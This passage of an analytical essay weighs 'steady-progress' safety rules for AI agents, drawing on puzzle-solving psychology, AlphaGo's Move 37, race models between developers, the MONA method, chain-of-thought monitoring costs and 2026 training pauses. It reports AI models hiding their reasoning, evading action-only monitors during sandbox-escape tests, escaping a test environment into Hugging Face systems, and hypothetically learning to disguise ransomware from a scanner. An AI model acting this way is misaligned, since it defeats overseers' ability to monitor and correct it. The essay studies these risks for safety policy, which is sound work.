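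Step scores also apply only to the reasoning a model writes down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers may therefore increase this ability simply by building better models.

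When a model hides some of its reasoning, a steady-progress rule on written steps blocks fewer useful detours but also gives less protection. A model that tries the wrong discount and corrects it silently writes only the three good steps about the coat and gets full marks. A model that silently works out a harmful plan can also write only good steps. An overseer could watch actions instead, but the institute found that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

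## Experiments on whether people recognise a useful detour

When a safety rule relies on a person to judge progress, the detour loss depends on how often that person mistakes a useful detour for a setback. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people solving a puzzle themselves will take a step that seems to lead away from the goal, which is a related but different question.

### Bringing two travellers back

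In the river-crossing puzzle, three hobbits and three orcs want to cross a river in a boat that holds two and can't cross empty. If the orcs on either bank outnumber the hobbits there, they eat the hobbits. Older versions have missionaries and cannibals. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings, and the table shows the middle of it.

| Crossing | In the boat | Starting bank afterwards | Far bank afterwards |
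|---|---|---|---|
| 4, back | 1 orc | 3 hobbits, 1 orc | 2 orcs |
| 5, across | 2 hobbits | 1 hobbit, 1 orc | 2 hobbits, 2 orcs |
| 6, back | 1 hobbit, 1 orc | 2 hobbits, 2 orcs | 1 hobbit, 1 orc |
| 7, across | 2 hobbits | 2 orcs | 3 hobbits, 1 orc |
| 8, back | 1 orc | 3 orcs | 3 hobbits |

Suppose the monitored measure is the number of travellers still on the starting bank. Over the solution it goes 6, 4, 5, 3, 4, 2, 4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 0. Every return trip raises it, so the strict rule forbids every solution. A rise budget of 1 allows the ordinary returns, but the agent gets stuck after the fifth crossing because the sixth has to bring two travellers back. An overseer who checked only after each trip to the far bank would see 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, which stalls once but never rises.

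According to the textbook account, which goes back to experiments by John Thomas in 1974, people slow down and make mistakes at the sixth crossing because it looks like a retreat. But the rules also make mistakes easier there. Three of the five possible boatloads are illegal: one hobbit, one orc, or two orcs. Taking both hobbits back is legal but only undoes the previous move, so the solver has to take back one of each. The share of illegal options is higher here than on any other return trip on this route, so even someone choosing at random would break the rules most often here. A solver reluctant to retreat would also try to send back one traveller instead of two, and both ways of doing so are illegal. Counting errors at this point therefore can't separate reluctance to retreat from trouble with the rules.

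Those two difficulties seem to have different causes. Jeffries, Polson and colleagues, in *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems*, gave people the same puzzle under four cover stories. The story greatly affected how many illegal moves people made, but not how many legal moves they needed. Knowles and Delaney (2005), in *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost*, found the same pattern by another method. Some of their students had to rate the pleasantness of ten words, shown for three seconds each, whenever they let the orcs outnumber the hobbits. These students made fewer illegal moves, but their number of legal moves didn't change. The penalty seems to have made them check the rules more carefully without helping them see which legal moves were useful.

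Of Knowles and Delaney's 70 students, 64 solved the puzzle within 20 minutes. Every solution includes the two-traveller return at the sixth crossing, so at least 91% of the students eventually made the move that looks like a retreat. Some may have made it only because they were tired of going back and forth, since there is no other way to make progress in the puzzle.

### Competing rules of thumb

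People judge a crossing by more than how many travellers it moves. Herbert Simon and Stephen Reed proposed in 1976 that solvers begin by trying to keep hobbits and orcs balanced on each bank and also avoid returning to earlier positions. Both habits favour the correct sixth crossing, because it leaves as many hobbits as orcs on each bank and the only legal alternative is to go back to the previous position.

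Schmalhofer and Polson (1986), in *A production system model for human problem solving*, built a computer model in which the goal of balance competes with the goal of getting everyone across, and chance decides which one prevails at a given moment. Before building it, they ran an experiment that put participants closer to the position of an overseer than most experiments do. They gave 120 students a larger puzzle, with five travellers of each kind and a boat for three. Two groups saw a list on the screen of every possible move and the position it would lead to, while a control group saw only the current position.

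The list made no difference. The two groups that had it averaged 27.9 legal moves and the control group 27.1, although the puzzle can be solved in eleven. They didn't choose their moves any faster either. Schmalhofer and Polson concluded that the students had ignored the list. A similar display did help in an earlier experiment with water jugs, so the result may be particular to river crossings. It still suggests that an overseer may gain little from seeing the immediate result of each step. The position after the sixth crossing looks worse than the one before it, and a picture of that position doesn't show why it is useful.

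In a laboratory class at Lancaster University, 88 students also tried a river-crossing puzzle for five minutes each. As their first move, 49% chose the one that took the most travellers across, 30% chose a balanced one and 21% chose something else. At a later decision, the figures were 40%, 32% and 28%, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. I would not rely on the exact percentages, because the published instructions describe the puzzle with three travellers of each kind, while the equipment and the choices analysed are for the version with five.

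 The preference for visible progress was real at the start, but about half the students did not follow it even then.

### Satisfactory progress and the nine dots

In 2001 the psychologists James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed a general theory of such choices. In their theory, solvers pick the move that seems to make the most progress and check it against a criterion, the amount of work left divided by the number of moves left. They carry on if the move meets the criterion, and look for a different kind of move only when every familiar one has failed.

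The main test was the nine-dot problem. Nine dots form a square of three rows, and the task is to draw four straight lines through all of them without lifting the pen. Fewer than one person in ten succeeds. The lines have to run past the edge of the square, and an older explanation for the failures was that people assume they must stay inside it.

The theory explains the difficulty by arithmetic. With nine dots and four lines, the first line must cancel at least 9/4, or 2.25, dots, so a line through three is enough. Six dots then remain for three lines, so each must cancel two. Somebody who draws along the top, down the right side and back along the bottom cancels 3, 2 and 2 dots, meeting the criterion each time. Two dots are left, and no single line from the pen's position reaches both. The solver meets failure only at the last line, and has many similar attempts to work through before giving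 up on the whole approach.

As this account predicts, MacGregor and colleagues found that more people solved the problem when the first line they were given stayed inside the square than when it left the square. If people were merely assuming a boundary, the line that left the square should have been the more helpful clue. A diagonal through the centre, for example, cancels three dots, and a second line along an edge cancels two. No third line inside the square can then cancel more than one, so the solver runs into trouble a line earlier and starts looking for alternatives. In a separate paper, Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor (2001) reported that hardly anyone could solve the basic problem even after practice with visual hints, which suggests that knowing lines may leave the square is not enough to find the right ones.

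The nine-dot problem contains no detour in the sense used here, although it is often grouped with river crossings. Each correct line reduces the number of dots remaining, from 9 to 6, 4, 2 and 0, so a strict steady-progress rule would allow the solution. People fail because bad lines cancel as many dots as good ones until the end, so their failures are weak evidence of how they react to a setback.

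A coin puzzle tests the effect of apparent progress more directly. Eight coins lie on a table, and the solver must move two of them so that every coin touches exactly three others. The solution requires stacking coins on top of others. In experiments published in 2002, Ormerod and two co-authors found that fewer people solved the puzzle when the starting arrangement offered moves on the flat table that seemed to make progress. People who had such moves were also less likely to use a visual hint.

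Supporters of a rival theory, that people fail because of unspoken assumptions, challenged this in 2013. They found that splitting the coins into separate groups helped, and that a coin tilted against another was an especially good hint. Depending on the version, between 29% and 60% of their solvers moved the hint coin first. In the 2002 experiment, where the hint coin lay flat on another, only 8% did. The tilt may simply have shown people which coin to move.

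A later experiment with 128 students at the University of Surrey compared the two hints and found that the tilted coin helped much more. Having tempting moves available made no overall difference, although it did affect how well the hints worked. Apparent progress can therefore distract people from a better plan, but how much it does so depends heavily on what else they can see.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, in a position where professionals would normally play closer to the edge. One of the English-language commentators, a player of the highest professional rank, called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion,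 found the move odd at first but soon came to admire it. Lee resigned after 211 moves, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

AlphaGo used a network trained to predict human moves, which estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol at about 1 in 10,000. But AlphaGo also looked ahead and estimated its chance of winning, and by that measure the move was the best available, so it was a detour only by human standards.

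The experts were quite puzzled by Move 37 at first, so whether a rule would have allowed it depends on the rule's exact form. A rule that blocks only steps the overseer confidently rates as setbacks might have allowed it, but one that requires the overseer's approval would not have. Fan Hui's change of mind suggests that more time can also help.

One win cannot show how much a veto would have reduced AlphaGo's chances. AlphaGo won four of the five games and might have won this one with an ordinary move. The experts were also sometimes right about its strange moves. In the fourth game, after an unexpected move by Lee, AlphaGo played several moves that commentators correctly judged to be mistakes, and it lost. People remember Move 37 because it worked, so it gives no idea of how often an overseer is right to reject a strange step.

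### From solving a puzzle to judging a plan

An overseer only has to check a plan, which can be much easier than finding one. Almost anyone can check a finished drawing for the nine-dot problem in seconds. A complete river-crossing plan is nearly as easy to check, because the overseer only has to look for illegal positions after each of eleven crossings. If overseers saw complete plans like these, solvers' low success rates would greatly overstate the detour loss.

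The advantage shrinks if the overseer sees one step at a time, because it then has to work out for itself what the sixth crossing makes possible. MacGregor and colleagues estimated that about a third of solvers look one move ahead, a third two and a third three. The number of travellers on the starting bank doesn't reach a new low until the ninth crossing, which is four moves ahead for someone choosing the sixth. An overseer that looked no further ahead than these solvers wouldn't see that the sixth crossing is useful unless the agent submitted the rest of its plan.

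Few studies have directly examined how people rate the intermediate steps of somebody else's plan. Lightman and colleagues' labellers rated such steps, but the results don't show how often a step they rated as neutral turned out to be necessary. In one related experiment on cooperation, pairs doing a simulated air-traffic-control task did best when one person acted and the other monitored and redirected them. This shows that a second person can improve decisions, but not whether that person tends to block useful detours.

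An agent can also tell the overseer what a step is for. Before the sixth crossing, it could point out that every other boatload either breaks the rules or undoes the last move. The overseer can confirm this by checking five cases, and should then approve the step even though it looks like a retreat. A similar explanation for Move 37 would have rested on predictions about the next hundred or more moves, which no commentator could have checked during the game. An overseer who accepts explanations that can't be checked will block fewer good detours, but an agent preparing to obstruct a camera can give such an explanation just as easily.

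## Which developers would loosen the rule: models of competition and the record so far

An overseer who blocks good detours costs the developer money, and the developer usually decides how strict the overseer may be. So whether a steady-progress rule would last depends on who pays for it and who would suffer from the accidents it prevents.

### When dropping the rule pays

Let L be the detour loss in money, including any customers who leave for a better product. Let Δp be the amount by which the rule lowers the probability of an accident, H the total harm an accident would do, and s the share of that harm that falls on the developer. A developer that considers only its own gains and losses does better without the rule when

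$$L > s\,\Delta p\,H.$$

In an example with invented numbers, a developer loses 10 by keeping a rule that lowers the risk of an accident by 2 percentage points. An accident would cause harm of 1,000, and the developer would bear 30% of it. The rule prevents expected harm of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and the developer's share is 6. The developer drops the rule because it gains 10 and loses only 6, even though the harm to society outweighs the gain by 10. It would keep the rule if it bore more than half of the harm, or if the rule lowered the risk by more than about 3.3 percentage points.

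The loss L is largest for developers whose systems do work full of detours that the measure wrongly counts as setbacks. A better measure can remove the loss, as walking distance did on the wall grid, but only where somebody can compute it. A company that sells an agent for laboratory research would lose much more under the safety rule than one that sells a warehouse planner, because laboratory research lacks the formal rules that warehouse planning has for computing such a measure.

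The developer also loses sales only if customers notice the difference, and they notice it soonest when they buy on measured results, such as benchmark scores. A developer with such customers may even see a drop in quality that isn't real, since in the MONA coding task the agents with the higher measured reward wrote the worse programs. But good measurement can also make the rule less necessary. If a computer checks every proof that a system produces, a proof that nobody understands does little harm. If such checks meant that the rule in the example lowered the risk by only half a point, it would prevent expected harm of 5 at a cost of 10, and society as well as the developer would be better off without it.

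Close rivals affect both sides of the inequality. They can turn a slightly worse product into a large loss of sales, and customers who switch to a rival without the rule take some of the risk with them. Suppose this halves the reduction in risk, to 1 point. The developer then saves 3 instead of 6 and society saves 10 instead of 20, which only just covers the loss. (Sales that move to a rival aren't lost to society, so the true balance is somewhat better.)

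The inequality predicts that the developer under the most pressure to loosen the rule would be one that sells measurable results on tasks with many detours that the rule misreads, has close rivals and bears little of the harm. Nobody has good estimates of L, Δp, H or s for a real AI company.

### Races between developers

The inequality takes rivals' behaviour as given, whereas in race models every developer responds to the others. An early race model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, dates from 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each developer in this model has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. The developer with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins the race, and a disaster leaves everybody with nothing.

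Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.2. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser. The laggard has nothing to lose by cutting its safety to zero, so the leader can be sure of winning only if its own safety level stays below 0.2. The chance of disaster is then about 80%. With a lead of 0.6, it would be about 40%.

The leader can choose a higher safety level if losing is less bad for the laggard. If a safe win by the leader is worth 0.5 to the laggard, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4. To overtake it, the laggard would have to lower its own safety level below 0.2, which would give it less than a 0.2 chance of a prize of 1. If it stays behind, it has a 0.4 chance of getting 0.5, an expected value of 0.2. A windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit, would also make winning matter less.

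AI researchers use the term "safety tax", or "alignment tax", for the performance that a developer gives up for safety. In this model, a developer gives up one unit of score for each unit of safety. The tax from a steady-progress rule would vary much more. A developer that is behind could easily keep a rule whose measure is descending, because it might not have to give up any performance, but it could not keep a rule that blocked its main product.

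The models also differ on who suffers from an accident. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip safety avoid its cost and move faster, but only they bear the risk. A reckless rival can therefore hurt a careful developer only by winning the race. If an accident would harm every developer, a careful one may lose everything even if its own system is safe.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of a shared disaster, even a very large one, need not make everybody stop. When the winner gains a large advantage, the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable, and the players in its model race however large the catastrophe is. For example, a developer may expect its rival to take the same risk in any case. It then faces the same catastrophe whether or not it holds back, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision.

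In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result by letting companies watch and respond to each other. In their model, two companies advance their technology at a fixed speed until they stop for good. Development risks a disaster that would end all profits, and this risk never falls as the technology advances. Once both companies have stopped, the risk ends, but they keep profiting from what they have built.

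If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues once the risk of disaster from doing so exceeds the proportional gain in profit. For example, if another month of development would permanently raise profits by 4% and carries a 3% risk of disaster, a company may continue. If the risk is 5%, it stops, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too.

This restraint depends on good information and trust. Racing forever can become self-sustaining when companies learn of a rival's stop too slowly, or when each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, meaning neither company gains by changing course alone. Faster detection can then do harm at first, because a company that can soon confirm its rival's stop has a reason to let the rival stop first.

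Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also let companies slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the fastest speed of development, and there is a risk of disaster only while the leading company's technology is ahead of it. Suppose two equal companies have just reached the safety limit. They do at least as well by advancing at the pace of safety research as by racing when

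$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta),$$

where λ summarises the rate of disaster if they race, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Suppose full-speed progress by both would raise profits by 10% a year, and safety research advances at 40% of full speed. Racing then adds 6 percentage points a year to profit growth, so pacing is better when the disaster rate is above 6% a year.

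Companies may race even when both would prefer to pace. At intermediate risks, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and racing stops being one only at high risks. Faster safety research and more patient companies make pacing more likely. In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind always races. The leader goes no more than a chosen distance past the safety limit, then waits until safety research or its rival catches up. This suggests that laggards would be the first to drop a steady-progress rule if it slows development, as the 2016 model also suggests.

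Whether a larger disaster restrains companies depends on whether one company's restraint changes what the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint can have this effect if the companies can observe each other well enough. A steady-progress rule would be hard for rivals to observe, because they can see that a company has released nothing for months but not which steps its training allows. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain the longer companies can hide new capabilities from each other, because a company that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

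### What MONA's designers advise

Of the methods tested on language models, MONA is the closest to a steady-progress rule, but Farquhar and colleagues, who developed it, do not recommend it for present systems. They expect it to earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning "almost by definition", and they think it would be difficult or impossible to find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 with it. They considered the agents of early 2025 too weak, and their uses too low in stakes, to justify that loss in performance. In terms of the inequality, they judged Δp times H to be small.

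They advise developers of such systems to watch for reward hacking and correct it when it appears. They expect this to stop working as agents improve, and give the example of an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware in phishing emails. A scanner on outgoing code would probably catch the ransomware. But if the developer then used the scanner's verdict as a training signal, the agent might learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner missed it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't look useful to an overseer.

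Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They therefore make an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures of some safety property and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. These developers may already need MONA. They think models may eventually be able to copy themselves or resist correction, and that other developers might then need MONA too, though it would not be enough.

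The judgement that stakes are low soon looked outdated. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for offensive cyber skills escaped from their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. This strengthens the case for some restriction on agents but doesn't show that MONA would have prevented the breach.

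### Permission to relax, but no rule to relax

As far as public documents show, no leading developer has adopted a steady-progress rule or trained a released model with MONA, so none is documented as having dropped either. DeepSeek came closest when it abandoned process rewards for R1, but it cited the model's exploitation of those rewards and the computation they required, not competition.

OpenAI has written down conditions under which it might relax other safeguards. Its *Preparedness Framework* rules out releasing a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For the next level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. But the April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm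 that the risks had changed and then announce the adjustment. It would also have to avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm and keep its safeguards more protective than those of its competitors.

The clause shows that a developer's safety rules can depend directly on a rival's conduct, as assumed in the race models. It permits OpenAI to relax its rules but is not evidence that the company has done so. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

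### Why OpenAI avoids scoring the reasoning

A developer might refuse to score a model's steps for safety reasons as well as competitive ones. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says the company's main bet for checking how its models behave in new situations is to monitor their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. OpenAI trains on the results of this reasoning and tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive in training to hide bad intentions there.

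*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes the same argument. Training shapes the reasoning only through the reward for the final answer, so the reasoning may contain things that the model would learn to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

A steady-progress rule on written reasoning would work against this if the developer used it as a training signal, because the model would learn to write reasoning that looks like progress and a monitor would learn less from reading it. The conflict is smaller if the rule applies only to actions, such as running a program or sending a message, which OpenAI already scores. A developer could also use the rule to check a finished model, without training on the results. But a company's decision not to score reasoning steps doesn't show that it was saving money or trying to keep up with a rival.

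OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures one drawback of keeping reasoning readable. It reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. However, the smaller model needs more computing power to produce its answers and may be slightly less capable. The company calls this a "monitorability tax" and says that accepting it may become necessary as models improve and the stakes rise. OpenAI trained each model only once and tested the models on mathematics, science and coding, so the tax could be different on other work.

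Running the monitors costs money as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, though this varies widely by workload. A company that monitored half of the computing it uses to run models would therefore need about 10% more in total. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and has not said how much of its computing it monitors.

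This overhead adds computing to every monitored step but rules out no plan, so unlike a detour loss, it can't make a task impossible for a developer. A company can also budget for 20% more computing more easily than for discoveries that a rule would prevent, because nobody knows what those discoveries would have been.

The protection this money buys may also be shrinking. Pachocki writes that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning. One cause is that models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company often has to supervise those messages. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

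### Pauses and their cost

Developers do sometimes accept delays for safety. The table lists three cases from 2026. The first comes from OpenAI's August post and the second from its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. The third comes from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

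| Company and date | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned run until further notice | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that a coming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
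| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | To improve security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

None of these pauses is a steady-progress rule, because a pause determines when a company trains a model, not which steps the model may take. But they do show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay in a close race, which is evidence against the simplest prediction, that competition makes every company go as fast as it can.

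It is harder to establish how much this set the developers back. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. If the reassignment lasts, it may set Anthropic back more than the delay.

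Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a pause restrains a developer. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a false public claim of this kind.

A third commenter explained why a worried company might slow down but not stop. Suppose the company believes the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it leads and 60% if a rival does. If it stopped while a rival went on to take the lead, that chance would fall by 20 percentage points. A company could use the same argument to drop a steady-progress rule for what it saw as safety reasons. The argument depends on the company's own estimate of how much safer it is than its rivals, and a company has obvious reasons to overrate itself.

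OpenAI and Anthropic didn't slow down together. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, a few days before OpenAI announced its new safety practices in August, Anthropic had said it needed no pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI slowed down anyway. In January 2026, by contrast, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both supported a pause only if everyone else paused too, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. A short pause after a serious incident may set a company back so little, or protect its own interests so well, that it will act alone. A permanent rule with a large detour loss would test that willingness much more severely.

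### Liability, audits and shared standards

Making developers bear more of the harm would change the inequality most directly. In the example, the developer keeps the rule once its share of the harm rises above 50%. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, companies lose only their own future profits in a disaster. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also took account of losses to the rest of society. They do not analyse liability law, such as how large damages would have to be or whether courts could trace the harm to one developer.

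A shared rule would reduce the loss L instead. Suppose half of the loss of 10 in the example is business that goes to rivals. If every rival has to follow the same rule, the loss falls to 5, which is less than the 6 the developer saves, so it keeps the rule even though its share of the harm is still 30%. The remaining loss is useful work that no company's system can do any more, which a shared rule doesn't change. If that work were worth 8, every developer would still gain by breaking the rule in secret.

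Both companies have called for common standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, developers would have to show at each new level of capability that they had adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass. According to the summary, OpenAI also described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage.

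OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Like a steady-progress rule, this would require evidence before work could continue. But the evidence would be about the safety of the whole run, and the model could still take detours within a task.

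Some people outside the companies want firmer commitments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down. The Next Web quotes Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety group Fathom, as saying that the strength and duration of OpenAI's effort would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. But critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that already lead.

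Any shared rule about training steps would need inspectors with access to training records, because a company could drop the rule without changing anything that customers or rivals can see. Pachocki suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety standards. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals for legislation, which include evaluators who work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. These evaluators might be able to check whether a company was still applying such a rule.
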